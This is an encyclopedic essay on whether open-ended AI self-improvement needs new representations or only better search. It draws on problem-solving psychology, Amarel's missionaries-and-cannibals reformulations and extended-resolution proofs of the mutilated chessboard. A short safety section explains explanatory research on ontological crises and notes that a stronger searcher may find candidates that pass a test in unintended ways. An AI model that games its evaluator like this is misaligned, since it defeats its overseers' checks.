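# Does open-ended AI self-improvement require changes of representation, or only better search?

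## Search, representation and self-improvement: what the question asks

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-improvement is a lasting change that a system makes to itself and that raises its later performance. It is open-ended if the system keeps producing new and useful results without a fixed final objective. The best-known version of the idea dates from the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". This was theoretical for decades, but parts of it are now routine engineering. AI companies use agents, which are language models equipped with tools and memory, to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour.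 This figure measures working time rather than results, and people at the company still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

How far AI self-improvement can go depends partly on an older question about problem solving. A solver that is stuck can search harder for an answer in its existing terms, or it can change the terms. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that open-ended AI must be able to change the terms, and that stronger search will not give it that ability. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "search", "terms" and "open-ended" mean.

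### Problem spaces and search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s began writing programs that imitated human problem solving, supplied most of the vocabulary. A problem space consists of the states a solver can consider, the operators that lead from one state to another, and the test for whether the goal has been reached. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, gives the example of driving through an unfamiliar neighbourhood to find an address. The states are the places the car can be, the operators are the turns the driver can take, and the test is whether the house is the right one.

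Search means trying candidates within a given problem space, however cleverly the solver picks them. A driver looking for a higher house number who follows the rising numbers searches better than one who turns at random, but both search the same streets. Researchers call such rules of thumb heuristics. The solver uses some to choose an action before knowing its outcome, and others to decide, after seeing the outcome, whether to continue or back up. Much of this happens in the head, as when a chess player imagines a move, dislikes the resulting position and takes the move back.

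### Representations and primitives

A representation is the terms in which a solver describes a problem, and those terms fix what the solver can consider and at what cost. The vision scientist David Marr, in his 1982 book *Vision*, illustrated this with numerals. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman ones. Anyone can see at a glance that 1000 is a power of ten in Arabic notation, and powers of two are just as obvious in binary, but each notation hides what the other shows. Multiplication is easy in both and miserable in Roman numerals. (Marr thought this a key reason why Rome failed to develop mathematics, which is a lot to blame on a notation.)

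Representational change means describing a problem in new terms that add, remove or regroup what the solver can consider. In one game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people find this hard. It becomes easier if the players write the numbers in a square, with 2, 9, 4 in the top row, 7, 5, 3 in the middle and 6, 1, 8 at the bottom. Exactly eight sets of three numbers add up to 15, and they are the rows, columns and diagonals of the square, so the players are playing noughts and crosses. The rules and legal moves have not changed, but a child can now play the game well.

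The basic units of a representation are its primitives, which can be concepts, definitions, operators, or functions in a code library. In a cookery book, "make a white sauce" may be a single step, though a beginner has to do it as three (melt butter, stir in flour, add milk). An experienced cook plans a meal using larger steps like "make a white sauce".

### Evaluators, self-improvement and open-endedness

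An evaluator is whatever ranks one candidate above another. For a runner choosing between two pairs of shoes, it may be a stopwatch. For an AI system, it may be a test suite, a proof checker, or a reward, which is the numerical score that guides its training.

Self-improvement needs an evaluator, because "better" has no meaning without one. The improvement also has to last, as when learning to touch-type improves every document a person types afterwards, rather than just the one in which they correct an error. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the term more broadly to include systems that only revise their own answers. That sense is too broad here, because revising an answer doesn't change the system.

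Open-endedness is the hardest of these terms to pin down. A jigsaw puzzle has a last piece, whereas cookery has no last dish, and a new technique makes further dishes possible. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned this intuition into a definition with two conditions. An observer watches a system's products appear one after another and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the products up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if, for any t and any later T, some still later product T′ is harder to predict:

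E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if more history always helps, so that for t < t′ < T

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Television static fails on novelty, because an observer soon learns that it is noise and has nothing more to learn. A television that jumps between unrelated channels fails on learnability, because past channels do not help the observer predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a series of aircraft designs that is open-ended to an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from it and a vastly knowledgeable alien would find nothing new in it.

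AlphaGo, the program that learned Go by playing against itself, was open-ended by this definition while it trained, because it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from. Yet the board, the legal moves and the condition for winning never changed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires that there be no fixed objective or predefined end, which rules AlphaGo out. An older list of conditions by Soros and Stanley, which Hughes and colleagues review, includes the condition that a representation must not limit how complex the system's products can become. Adopting that condition settles part of the question by definition. The more useful question is what a system needs to keep producing useful results when, unlike in Go, nobody has specified the moves and the win condition in advance.

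### Three places where the representation can change

An AI system's representation has several parts, and people who disagree about whether it has changed are often looking at different ones.

The neural network contains features, which are patterns of numerical activity that stand for properties of the input. Training shapes these features, and nobody writes them by hand. AlphaGo's features changed throughout its training even though the rules of Go did not. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) offers a human parallel from chess. A novice sees separate empty squares where an expert sees an open file, a clear column running towards the opponent.

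A system also has an explicit vocabulary, made up of the code libraries it can call, the definitions it can cite and the formal language in which it writes proofs. Both people and the system can read this vocabulary. An agent that writes a function, stores it and later calls it by name has added a primitive to this vocabulary without changing its network's weights.

The terms in which success is judged can also change. A school changes them if it switches from measuring reading in words per minute to asking questions about the meaning of a text, but not if it only raises the required speed.

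Chen and colleagues sort their papers into categories that roughly match these places. Some systems retrain their own weights (the numbers that make up a network), some edit their harness (the code, tools, prompts and memory around the model), and some work on their evaluators. The match is loose because a system can modify itself without changing any terms. An agent that edits its own code to make ten attempts at a problem instead of five has made a lasting improvement to itself, but only by searching more. Chen and colleagues also point out that their scheme takes the objective as given. It has a category for improving the judge but none for discovering that the judge was applying the wrong criterion.

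Most existing work judges success by a fixed standard. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their survey improve a system against a fixed, external evaluator. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that 69% of the 45 systems it covers improve against a closed, machine-checkable target, such as a test suite or an answer key, and that the procedure that produces the improvements is almost always a fixed program. Cao and Yang describe a "vocabulary gap", the difficulty of inventing new primitives and keeping them, and a "verifier gap", the difficulty of judging a primitive whose value will show only in later use. In July 2026 they wrote, based on published descriptions of systems rather than measurement, that no general AI system had clearly closed both gaps.

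### What one new operator is worth

Suppose a solver has 10 operators and the shortest solution takes 12 steps. With 10 choices at each step, there are 10¹², or a trillion, sequences of that length. At a thousand sequences a second, trying them all would take about 32 years.

Now suppose the solution consists of the same three-step pattern performed four times, and the solver adds an operator that carries out the whole pattern at once, as "make a white sauce" does for the cook. The solver now has 11 operators instead of 10, but the solution is only 4 steps long, so the search covers 11⁴, or 14,641, sequences and takes 15 seconds.

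The gain depends on how often the pattern occurs. If it never occurs, the extra operator just adds an option to try at every step, and the search grows to 11¹² possibilities, about 3.1 trillion.

| Times the pattern occurs in the solution | Steps needed | Sequences to try | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new operator | 12 | 10¹² = 1,000,000,000,000 | 32 years |
| 0 | 12 | 11¹² = 3,138,428,376,721 | 99 years |
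| 1 | 10 | 11¹⁰ = 25,937,424,601 | 300 days |
| 2 | 8 | 11⁸ = 214,358,881 | 2.5 days |
| 3 | 6 | 11⁶ = 1,771,561 | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | 11⁴ = 14,641 | 15 seconds |

Adding one useless operator triples the solver's work, and adding ten would give it 20 choices at each step and multiply the work by 2¹², or 4,096. A system that invents primitives freely therefore needs a way to tell useful ones from useless ones. Cao and Yang propose a formal test that weighs the burden of adding a primitive against what it saves across a family of tasks.

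Better search can also greatly reduce the number of sequences to try. A heuristic that reliably narrowed the choice to two of the ten original operators at each step would leave 2¹², or 4,096, sequences, which is fewer than with the new operator. So a large speed-up doesn't prove that a system has changed its representation. Faster hardware helps much less. A machine a thousand times as fast would cut the 32 years to under 12 days, but a solution three steps longer would take it 32 years again.

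### In principle and within a budget

The packaged operator only does what three old operators could do in a row, so given enough time, the solver could reach the same results without it. The question therefore has two readings, with different answers.

In principle, search is enough if the starting language is universal, meaning that it can express any computation. A search can list every possible program in order of length and run them all in alternation, so that one that never stops cannot block the rest. It will eventually find the program you want. Zhang and colleagues' agents edit their own code in Python, a universal language, and so have the potential to build "any computable machine". But even a program of only 25 characters, at eight bits per character, is one of 2²⁰⁰ candidates of its length, or about 10⁶⁰. Exhaustive search also needs a test that recognises the right program,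 which an open-ended task may lack. Zhang and colleagues note that their actual results come from finite benchmarks, with an unchanging language model and a fixed method of evaluation.

When a solver's computation is limited, its representation determines what it can reach. Simon (1978), in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, distinguishes two ways in which representations can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if a solver can construct each from the other without loss. They are computationally equivalent if the solver can also draw the same conclusions from each with about the same amount of work. His example is a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with one line that cuts it into two squares and another that joins two opposite corners. The problem is whether the lines cross inside the rectangle. A solver can prove that they do from the axioms of geometry. It can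 also give the corners coordinates and solve two equations: if the rectangle is 2 units by 1, the lines are x = 1 and y = x/2, and they meet at (1, ½). Or it can draw the figure and look. All three representations contain the same information, but they require different amounts of work, at least for people.

Larkin and Simon quantified such a difference. They wrote out the steps a simple program would take to solve a physics problem with three pulleys and two weights, first from a list of sentences and then from a diagram. Both solutions use the same laws of physics and the same seven inferences. The program has to check items in the list 138 times to find the facts it needs, but it needs almost no search with the diagram because the facts for each inference lie next to each other. The figure of 138 depends on the program reading its list in order. A better index would lower it, but adding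 an index would also change how the program stores the problem.

The dispute about self-improvement concerns this budgeted reading: whether, within the budgets real systems have, better heuristics and more computing power can keep producing new results, or whether progress stalls until the system finds new terms. Nobody doubts that unlimited search in a universal language would succeed, but no system has unlimited search. The line between search and change of representation is not perfectly sharp, because a system can also search among possible representations. It is then searching one space for a change to another, so we have to say which space we mean.

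### Whether goals survive new terms

The other half of the question is about safety. People state a system's goal in particular terms, and the system may lose those terms if it changes the concepts it uses. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, in which an agent adopts a new model of the world and its old goal is no longer well defined in that model. As a mild everyday example, a contract that fixed a price in Deutschmarks needed a conversion rule when the euro replaced the mark. An official exchange rate supplied that rule, but there is no official rule for translating an AI system's old concepts into its new ones.

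Better search within a fixed problem space leaves the test for success unchanged, but a stronger searcher is more likely to find candidates that pass the test in ways nobody intended. The question is whether changing the representation also risks changing what the test means or making it meaningless. Some changes of terms clearly don't carry this risk. For example, the packaged operator can be expanded into three old steps, so a goal stated in the old terms keeps its exact meaning. The risk comes from changes that discard old terms or rewrite the evaluator, and it is not obvious that a system could keep improving without ever making one.

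## 1913–1972: Gestalt psychology, heuristic search and the choice of representation

Psychologists were arguing about whether problem solvers need new terms decades before anyone could try the idea on a computer. In 1913 John Watson launched behaviourism, which dominated research on thinking until the 1950s and treated the mind as a collection of associations. In this account, a person expects B to follow A because B has followed A before. A solver in an unfamiliar situation has no such experience to draw on, and can only act at random until something works. The model was Edward Thorndike's cats, which clawed about inside a closed box until they happened to get out. Ohlsson points out that problem solving hardly exists on this view, since nothing a solver does with an unfamiliar problem beats chance.

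### The Gestalt school and restructuring

The Gestalt psychologists (*Gestalt* is German for shape or form) thought this was plainly false, because people and animals sometimes fail at a problem, stop, and then produce a whole solution without trial and error. Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. One, Sultan, failed for an hour to reach a banana outside the bars with two sticks, each too short. Later, while playing with the sticks, he fitted one into the end of the other and went straight back to pull in the banana. A behaviourist could reply that Sultan had lined up the sticks by luck. Max Wertheimer described a five-year-old trying to find the area of a parallelogram. The slanting ends bothered her until she saw that she could cut one off and fit it against the other to make a rectangle.

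In the Gestalt account, the solver works on the problem until reaching an impasse. The solver then restructures the problem, which means seeing different relations among its parts, and the answer often follows at once. An AI researcher would call this restructuring a change of representation.

Karl Duncker's candle problem is the best-known experiment. Duncker gave people candles, a book of matches, some tacks and a box, and asked them to fix a candle to a wall so that it could burn. The preferred solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. Some people received the tacks inside the box, and others received them separately. Both groups had the same objects and could do the same things with them, but those who had seen the box used as a container were slower to use it as a shelf and less likely to do so at all. Duncker called this functional fixedness.

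In *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, German and Defeyter (2000) ran a version in which 60 children had to help a toy bear reach a high shelf. Building bricks alone made too short a tower, so the children had to turn a box over and stack the bricks on top. When the box started out full of other objects, 40% of the seven-year-olds used it, after 115 seconds on average. When it started out empty, 89% did, after 29 seconds. Five-year-olds took about as long either way. The groups had only ten children each, but the pattern held in a study of 100 children. In that study, 18% of seven-year-olds used the full box and 89% used the empty one, compared with 64% and 65% of five-year-olds. German and Defeyter think five-year-olds see a box as being for whatever someone wants to do with it, so they have nothing to restructure.

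These experiments are good evidence that a solver's first description of a problem can keep them from noticing an available option. They don't explain how solvers replace a bad description with a better one, and neither did the Gestalt psychologists. Köhler looked for the answer in the brain's capacity to organise itself, but he gave no procedure for turning a bad structure into a good one.

### Thinking as search

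Newell and Simon began their reply with a stricter standard of explanation. In 1958, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, they proposed that explaining a piece of behaviour means writing a program that produces it. In *Human Problem Solving* (1971), Simon and Newell compared older theories to explaining a conjuring trick by saying that the rabbit "materialized". A computer cannot carry out an unexplained step like that, and "restructure the problem" is also unexplained until somebody spells out how to do it.

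Their own theory was that people search a problem space selectively. People have to be selective because they do one thing at a time, hold only a few symbols in short-term memory and visit about ten states a minute. With these limits, a space of a few thousand states is effectively infinite. Even the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which has only 243 states, is very hard for most adults.

One of their main examples was a sum in which each letter stands for a different digit:

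DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with D = 5.

Nine letters remain for nine digits, which allows 9!, or 362,880, assignments. Someone who tested five a minute would need about a month, yet many people finish in ten minutes by working on whichever column has the fewest unknowns. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9, and 0 is already taken. The same method determines every letter except N, B and O, which must share 6, 3 and 2. A good heuristic has removed nearly all the search without changing the states or the operators.

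To find out which heuristics people used, Newell and Simon asked them to think aloud. They worked out the problem space from the concepts and actions that a person considered in the transcript. They then translated the remarks, one by one, into a path through that space and looked for rules that would explain each choice. Finally, they ran the rules as a program and compared its steps with the person's. The method was thorough and very slow. Their analysis of one person's 20 minutes on DONALD + GERALD fills 95 pages of their 1972 book, also called *Human Problem Solving*.

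Their first program, the Logic Theorist, found proofs in symbolic logic. For the harder proofs it typically examined about 50 branches, whereas the number of possibilities in a blind search would have been hundreds or thousands of digits long. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, was an attempt to find one method for every task. It compared its current state with the goal, picked a difference, looked up an operator that reduces that kind of difference, and repeated. If it could not yet apply the operator, making it applicable became a new goal. Similarly, a traveller going from Leeds to Lisbon might decide to fly, notice that she is not at an airport, and look for a train to one.

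The theory accounted well for the behaviour that Newell and Simon studied most closely, in chess, logic and letter sums. It predicted the order in which people fill in the letters. It also explained why chess players, who can't hold many half-finished lines of analysis in memory, keep returning to the same position to start a new one. The General Problem Solver was less successful as a general theory of how people solve problems, because they often use other methods. Programmers also had to write a new table linking differences to operators for each kind of task, so they were supplying a good part of the knowledge.

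The programmer also supplied the problem space, which matters most for puzzles where choosing the space is the hard part. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, separate "move problems", which have clear states and operators, from insight problems, which can't be solved in the representation people are likely to start with. In one of their examples, a hiker walks up a mountain on Saturday and down the same path on Sunday, setting out at six each morning. Must he pass some spot at the same time on both days? You can't answer by calculating speeds, because the puzzle doesn't give any. But if you imagine both walks on the same day, with one hiker going up and another coming down, they have to meet.

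### Missionaries and cannibals

In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), the computer scientist Saul Amarel measured how much the choice of problem space matters. He used an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank or in the boat, the missionaries get eaten. Amarel started from the English wording and reformulated the puzzle five times.

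The most literal version tracks each person individually and treats every boarding, crossing and landing as a separate action. Each person is on the left bank, on the right bank or in the boat, which holds at most two people and is at one bank or the other. That makes 992 states, including many in which someone is eaten.

Amarel first dropped the rule that cannibals must not outnumber missionaries in the boat, by proving that the boat is safe whenever both banks are safe before and after the crossing. This is obvious for a two-seat boat, which can't hold a missionary and the two cannibals needed to outnumber him, but it is also true of bigger boats. The solver can then treat boarding, crossing and landing as one action and consider only the states in which everyone is ashore. Six people and a boat, each at one of two banks, give 2⁷, or 128, states.

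Next he dropped the names. A state became three numbers: the missionaries on the left bank, the cannibals on the left bank, and 1 or 0 for whether the boat is there. That leaves 4 × 4 × 2, or 32, states, and the first crossing offers 5 possible loads instead of 21. One shortest solution takes eleven crossings:

331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

Dropping the names is safe because the rules depend only on numbers, but a solver that only counts could not represent the goal of getting one particular missionary across first.

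People tend to get stuck at the sixth crossing (110 → 221), in which a missionary and a cannibal go back. This looks like a retreat to anyone who measures progress by the number of people across, but the only other legal move undoes the previous crossing.

Not every reformulation helped by itself. When Amarel rewrote the puzzle as a proof that the start leads to the goal, the search was exactly the same. His next step shortened it by using the fact that running a solution backwards gives another legal sequence of crossings, with the banks swapped. A solver that has found the first five crossings therefore also has the last five, and needs only one to join them, from 110 to its mirror image, 221. This reduces the search only a little in this puzzle, but in a search with ten choices at each of 12 steps, halving the depth would cut the number of sequences from a trillion to a million.

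Finally, Amarel drew the states on a grid, with the number of missionaries on the left bank along one side and the number of cannibals there along the other. Ten of the 16 squares are safe, and they form a Z. A solution slides along the top bar, jumps to the diagonal, jumps to the bottom bar and slides to the corner. Amarel reports that people found the puzzle much easier in this form, though he bases this on his experience, not an experiment. He then turned the slides and jumps into operators, each made up of a sequence of ordinary crossings.

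The Z also makes it easy to see when the zigzag route fails. Suppose there are N missionaries, N cannibals and k seats. To reach the diagonal, k missionaries cross and one returns with a cannibal, which leaves N − k + 1 missionaries on the left bank. They must all fit in the next boat, so

N − k + 1 ≤ k, or k ≥ (N + 1)/2.

Five of each therefore need a boat with three seats. With four seats, any number can cross, because the boat can keep taking two of each over and bringing one of each back.

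The difference between the versions grows with the puzzle:

| What the solver considers | States with 3 of each and 2 seats | States with 100 of each and 4 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Named people; boarding, crossing and landing | 992 | about 10⁶⁷ |
| Named people; whole crossings | 128 | about 3 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Numbers of people; whole crossings | 32 | 20,402 |
| Slides and jumps between key points | at most 7 | at most 9 |

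In the last version, the solver needs at most three slides or jumps, however many people are waiting. A routine then fills in the individual crossings.

These figures measure the search that remains after each reformulation. They do not include the work of finding the reformulations, which Amarel did himself rather than with a program. He thought existing theorem provers could show that the boat rule was redundant, and that the move from names to numbers could probably be automated. Programs that looked for symmetries also seemed feasible. But he wrote that there was "very little knowledge" about how a machine might choose the basic elements of a description, or discover something like the grid. He didn't know whether the grid would help a machine or only people, who are good at seeing shapes.

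In *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), John McCarthy observed that the puzzle has only 32 states, so any search will solve it. He was interested in an earlier step, and wanted a program that could read the English statement and arrive at Amarel's three numbers without help. The program would need common sense, such as knowing that boats can cross rivers, which is not stated in the puzzle. The programmer would also have to be honest, because it is easy to slip a hint about the solution into what is meant to be a plain translation. McCarthy tried to write such a translation in formal logic and judged that he had failed.

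### Where problem spaces come from

Critics complained that Simon and Newell's theory explained what people do only after somebody had specified the problem space, and the two largely agreed. Their own example was a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players, where the organiser wants a draw that needs as few matches as possible. There are far too many possible draws to search. But each match eliminates one player and 108 players must be eliminated, so every draw takes exactly 108 matches and no search is needed.

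They did reject a stronger version of the complaint, that the real problem solving is over once the solver has chosen a space. Solving one chess problem doesn't make the next one trivial, even though both use the same space.

That left the question of how people "generate a problem space when confronted with a new task". Simon and Newell listed six possible sources, and had the best evidence for the task instructions. Another was information that a solver picks up while working on the problem and that suggests a different space. They included this source, which is close to what the Gestalt psychologists meant by restructuring, on grounds of common sense, without direct evidence. Simon returned to it with Craig Kaplan in 1990, in a study of a chessboard puzzle. *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry* (Ohlsson, 1990) proposed that a stuck solver re-encodes an object as something else,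 for example by treating a line as the side of a triangle.

A few programs could already construct a sort of problem space. One, by Simon and Newell's student Tom Williams, took simplified instructions for a card or board game and played the game legally, though not well. But it combined the rules of each new game with concepts Williams had given it (card, hand, board and move), and it could not invent any he had left out.

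## 1964–2026: The mutilated chessboard, a puzzle that new definitions make short

Missionaries and cannibals is small enough for any search to solve, but McCarthy had already chosen a puzzle on which search does much worse. The philosopher Max Black published it in 1946. A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares.

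Dominoes can't cover the mutilated chessboard. Opposite corners have the same colour, so if the missing squares are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain. Every domino covers one black square and one white square. After 30 dominoes, only two black squares are left, and one domino can't cover both because black squares are never adjacent.

McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, offered the puzzle as a challenge to theorem-proving programs. The puzzle is easy to state in predicate calculus, the standard formal language of logic, but the usual proof is not, because it depends on colouring and counting, which the puzzle's statement doesn't mention. McCarthy conjectured that the puzzle would be very difficult for programs. McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, used it to illustrate a definition of a creative solution as one that involves concepts absent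 from both the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it. This definition describes the solution rather than the solver, so a program could produce a creative solution by any method.

The computer scientist Shmuel Winograd found a proof that uses odd and even numbers instead of colour. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the third, and so on down the board. There are seven boundaries between rows, and seven odd numbers add up to an odd number, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. By the same argument, the number of horizontal dominoes is odd. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board's 62 squares takes 31 dominoes,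 which is an odd number.

### How people find the colouring proof

In 1990 Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave people four versions of the board. One had blank squares, one had coloured squares, and two had squares labelled with alternating words, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". The puzzle was the same each time, but some versions drew more attention to the difference between neighbouring squares. The bread-and-butter group solved it about twice as fast as the group with blank squares and needed fewer hints. The other two groups fell in between. People expect a chessboard to have two colours, so colour is easy to ignore, but someone who sees "butter" on a chessboard is likely to wonder why it is there.

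Kaplan and Simon concluded that solvers first search among ways of placing dominoes, and later search for a better representation. There are too many representations to try at random, so solvers need a way to narrow the choice. One useful heuristic was to notice what stays the same from one failed attempt to the next. For example, someone who places 30 dominoes on each attempt will find that the two leftover squares are always black.

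The experiment supports the claim that people solve the puzzle sooner when the relevant feature is easier to notice. It is weaker evidence that they find the feature by search, since a more mysterious process of restructuring might also benefit from a cue. In *What makes an insight problem?*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2003) also mention a doubt about how far the account generalises, because it isn't clear which unchanging features would help with other insight problems. In Duncker's candle problem, for example, it is hard to see what failed attempts would have in common that would suggest using the box as a shelf.

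### Why search in the original terms fails

To give the puzzle to a modern solver, you turn it into yes-or-no variables. The 8×8 board has 112 places where a domino could go, and each gets a variable that is true if a domino is there. The rules become clauses, which are statements that at least one item on a list is true. For each square, one clause requires a domino on it and others prevent two dominoes from sharing it. The total is 356 clauses. The solver has to show that no assignment of values satisfies them all.

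The basic method of proof is resolution. Its only rule is that "A or B" follows from "A or x" and "B or not x". The proof is complete when it reaches a clause with nothing in it, which is a contradiction.

Resolution needs only two steps to prove that dominoes can't cover a 2×2 board with opposite corners missing. The domino on the top right square must extend left or down. The top left corner is missing, so the first step rules out "left". The bottom right corner is missing too, so the second step rules out "down" and no options remain.

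As the board gets larger, even the shortest resolution proof from the standard clauses grows exponentially. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially long proofs for the pigeonhole principle, which is that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. In *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019), de Rezende, Nordström and colleagues trace the later work, including exponential lower bounds for the mutilated chessboard.

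This theorem also limits solvers that don't appear to be writing proofs. A typical one guesses a value for a variable, follows the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Dixon, Ginsberg and Parkes (2011), in *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I*, explain that when no solution exists, this amounts to building a resolution proof. The solver therefore can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof takes. In the earlier example with ten operators, a good heuristic could save even more work than a new operator, but here no heuristic can get below that minimum, because the theorem covers every possible order of steps.

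*Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that KISSAT, one of the best solvers of this kind, produces a proof of more than 65 million clauses for the 20×20 board, a puzzle that takes only about 2,600 clauses to state. KISSAT can handle the ordinary 8×8 board, so brute force has solved McCarthy's original challenge but not the general puzzle.

### What a definition can do

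In 1966 the mathematician Grigori Tseitin described extended resolution, which adds to the rule above by letting a proof introduce a new variable defined in terms of existing ones. The definition is only an abbreviation, so it can't make a false statement provable, but it can make a proof exponentially shorter.

Stephen Cook used this to give a short proof of the pigeonhole principle. Suppose somebody claims to have put n + 1 pigeons in n separate holes. Define a new arrangement by removing the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon has just left. Now n pigeons are in n − 1 holes, still one to a hole. In symbols, if p(i, j) means that pigeon i is in hole j, the new variable is

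q(i, j) = p(i, j) or [p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j)].

Repeating this leads to two pigeons in one hole, which is plainly impossible. The proof's length grows as n⁴, whereas without the new variables it grows exponentially.

The chessboard proof needs definitions that involve counting. Suppose again that the missing corners are white. For each pair of neighboring columns, define the difference as the number of dominoes crossing between them whose left half is on black, minus the number whose left half is on white. The first column has one more black square than white, and each vertical domino covers one of each, so the first difference is +1. The crossing dominoes therefore cover one more white square than black in the second column, which leaves an extra black square there and makes the next difference +1 too. The same reasoning gives +1 at every later crossing, but the last column is also missing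 a white corner, so the dominoes can fill it only if the difference is −1.

Expressing this difference in the original variables takes an enormous number of clauses, but adding new variables for the running count reduces that to a few clauses per square.

### Who chose the definitions

*Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver (Extended Version)* (Bryant and Heule, 2023) describes a program that introduces definitions by itself. It works with decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that end in "true" or "false" and store identical parts only once. The program defines a new variable for each node it creates in a diagram.

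This freedom to define things was not enough. With either of its two general-purpose strategies, the program did no better than KISSAT and got no further than the 20×20 board in 1,000 seconds. Bryant and Heule then told it to work column by column. At each step it tracked which rows had a domino crossing into the next column and discarded everything else about the finished columns. It now reached 340×340, which has 289 times as many squares as the 20×20 board. When they kept the column order but turned off the discarding, it couldn't get beyond 10×10.

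A 340-row column has 2³⁴⁰ possible patterns of crossings, or about 10¹⁰², yet the largest diagram had just 29,239 nodes. A diagram that only keeps a running count of black minus white down one column of an n×n board needs

n²/4 + n − 1

nodes. For n = 340, that is 28,900 + 339, or exactly 29,239. The program had evidently constructed the colour count without having any concept of colour. People had chosen the order of work that made this possible.

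Bryant and colleagues wrote the count directly into the proof. Their counters record only the remainder after division by 3, so each has three possible values. Remainders after division by 2 would not distinguish +1 from −1, because both are odd. Earlier methods all needed more than a million clauses for a 50×50 board, but this one stayed below a million up to 140×140.

They then added lemmas, which are results that a proof establishes once and applies many times. One lemma shows that the count is the same on both sides of a strip of columns, and the proof applies it to each strip in turn. With this lemma, they could solve a 318×318 board in a million clauses, and dividing the strips into tiles raised that to 384×384. For boards of about 380×380 and larger, the tiled proof is shorter than the statement of the puzzle.

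| Method | Who chose the new variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KISSAT | No new variables | Over 65 million clauses at 20×20 |
| Decision diagrams, general strategies | The program | Stopped at 20×20 or below |
| Decision diagrams, column by column | The program, in an order set by people | Reached 340×340 |
| Counters | People | A million clauses at 140×140 |
| Counters, with lemmas for strips | People | A million clauses at 318×318 |
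| Counters, with lemmas for tiles | People; a statistical model set the tile sizes | A million clauses at 384×384 |

Checking the proofs is still slow. Bryant and colleagues could verify the lemma versions only up to 420×420, because the checking software took more than eight hours on larger boards.

Definitions help with other puzzles too. In one, the solver tries to colour an n×n board with n colours so that no queen could move between two squares of the same colour. A leading solver took 801 seconds to show that this is impossible on a 9×9 board, and did not finish a 10×10 board within an hour. Bryant and colleagues added the fact that every row, column and long diagonal must contain every colour, which follows from the rules but is hard to derive without new variables. The solver then took 0.26 seconds on the 9×9 board and 12.5 seconds on the 10×10 board. Here too, people spotted the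 useful fact. Bryant and colleagues suggest that future solvers might look for repeated patterns and automatically turn them into lemmas.

### Is finding a representation just another search?

One objection to drawing a large lesson from this puzzle is that a solver is still searching, only one level up, if it finds new definitions by trying candidates and keeping the good ones. Kaplan and Simon thought of human insight as this kind of search. Chronicle and colleagues describe a wider dispute in psychology between a "business as usual" view, in which insight uses the ordinary processes of problem solving, and a "special process" view.

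Kaplan's *AHA!* (1988) had already shown that a program could restructure a problem without a special mechanism for insight. His program simulated the candle problem with a network of units that strengthened or weakened one another. Some units represented the box of tacks as a single object, and others represented the box and the tacks separately. When an idea failed, Kaplan suppressed it, and the network settled on another, sometimes switching descriptions. The program needed four ideas to find a use for the box when every object was labelled and ten when none were, and it got stuck when only the tacks were labelled. People's success rates fell in the same order, from 100% to 85% to 77%. But Kaplan had supplied both descriptions of the box, so the program only had to choose between them.

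Inventing a description is harder. On the 8×8 board, the simplest definitions introduce a new variable that stands for "a and b", where a and b are existing variables or their negations. There are 24,864 such definitions. A sequence of ten gives at least 10⁴⁴ possibilities, and the counters need many more than ten. A half-built counter probably doesn't shorten the proof either, so the solver gets little sign that it is on the right track. Dixon and colleagues observed that hardly anyone used the more powerful proof systems in practice, because proofs in them are so hard to find.

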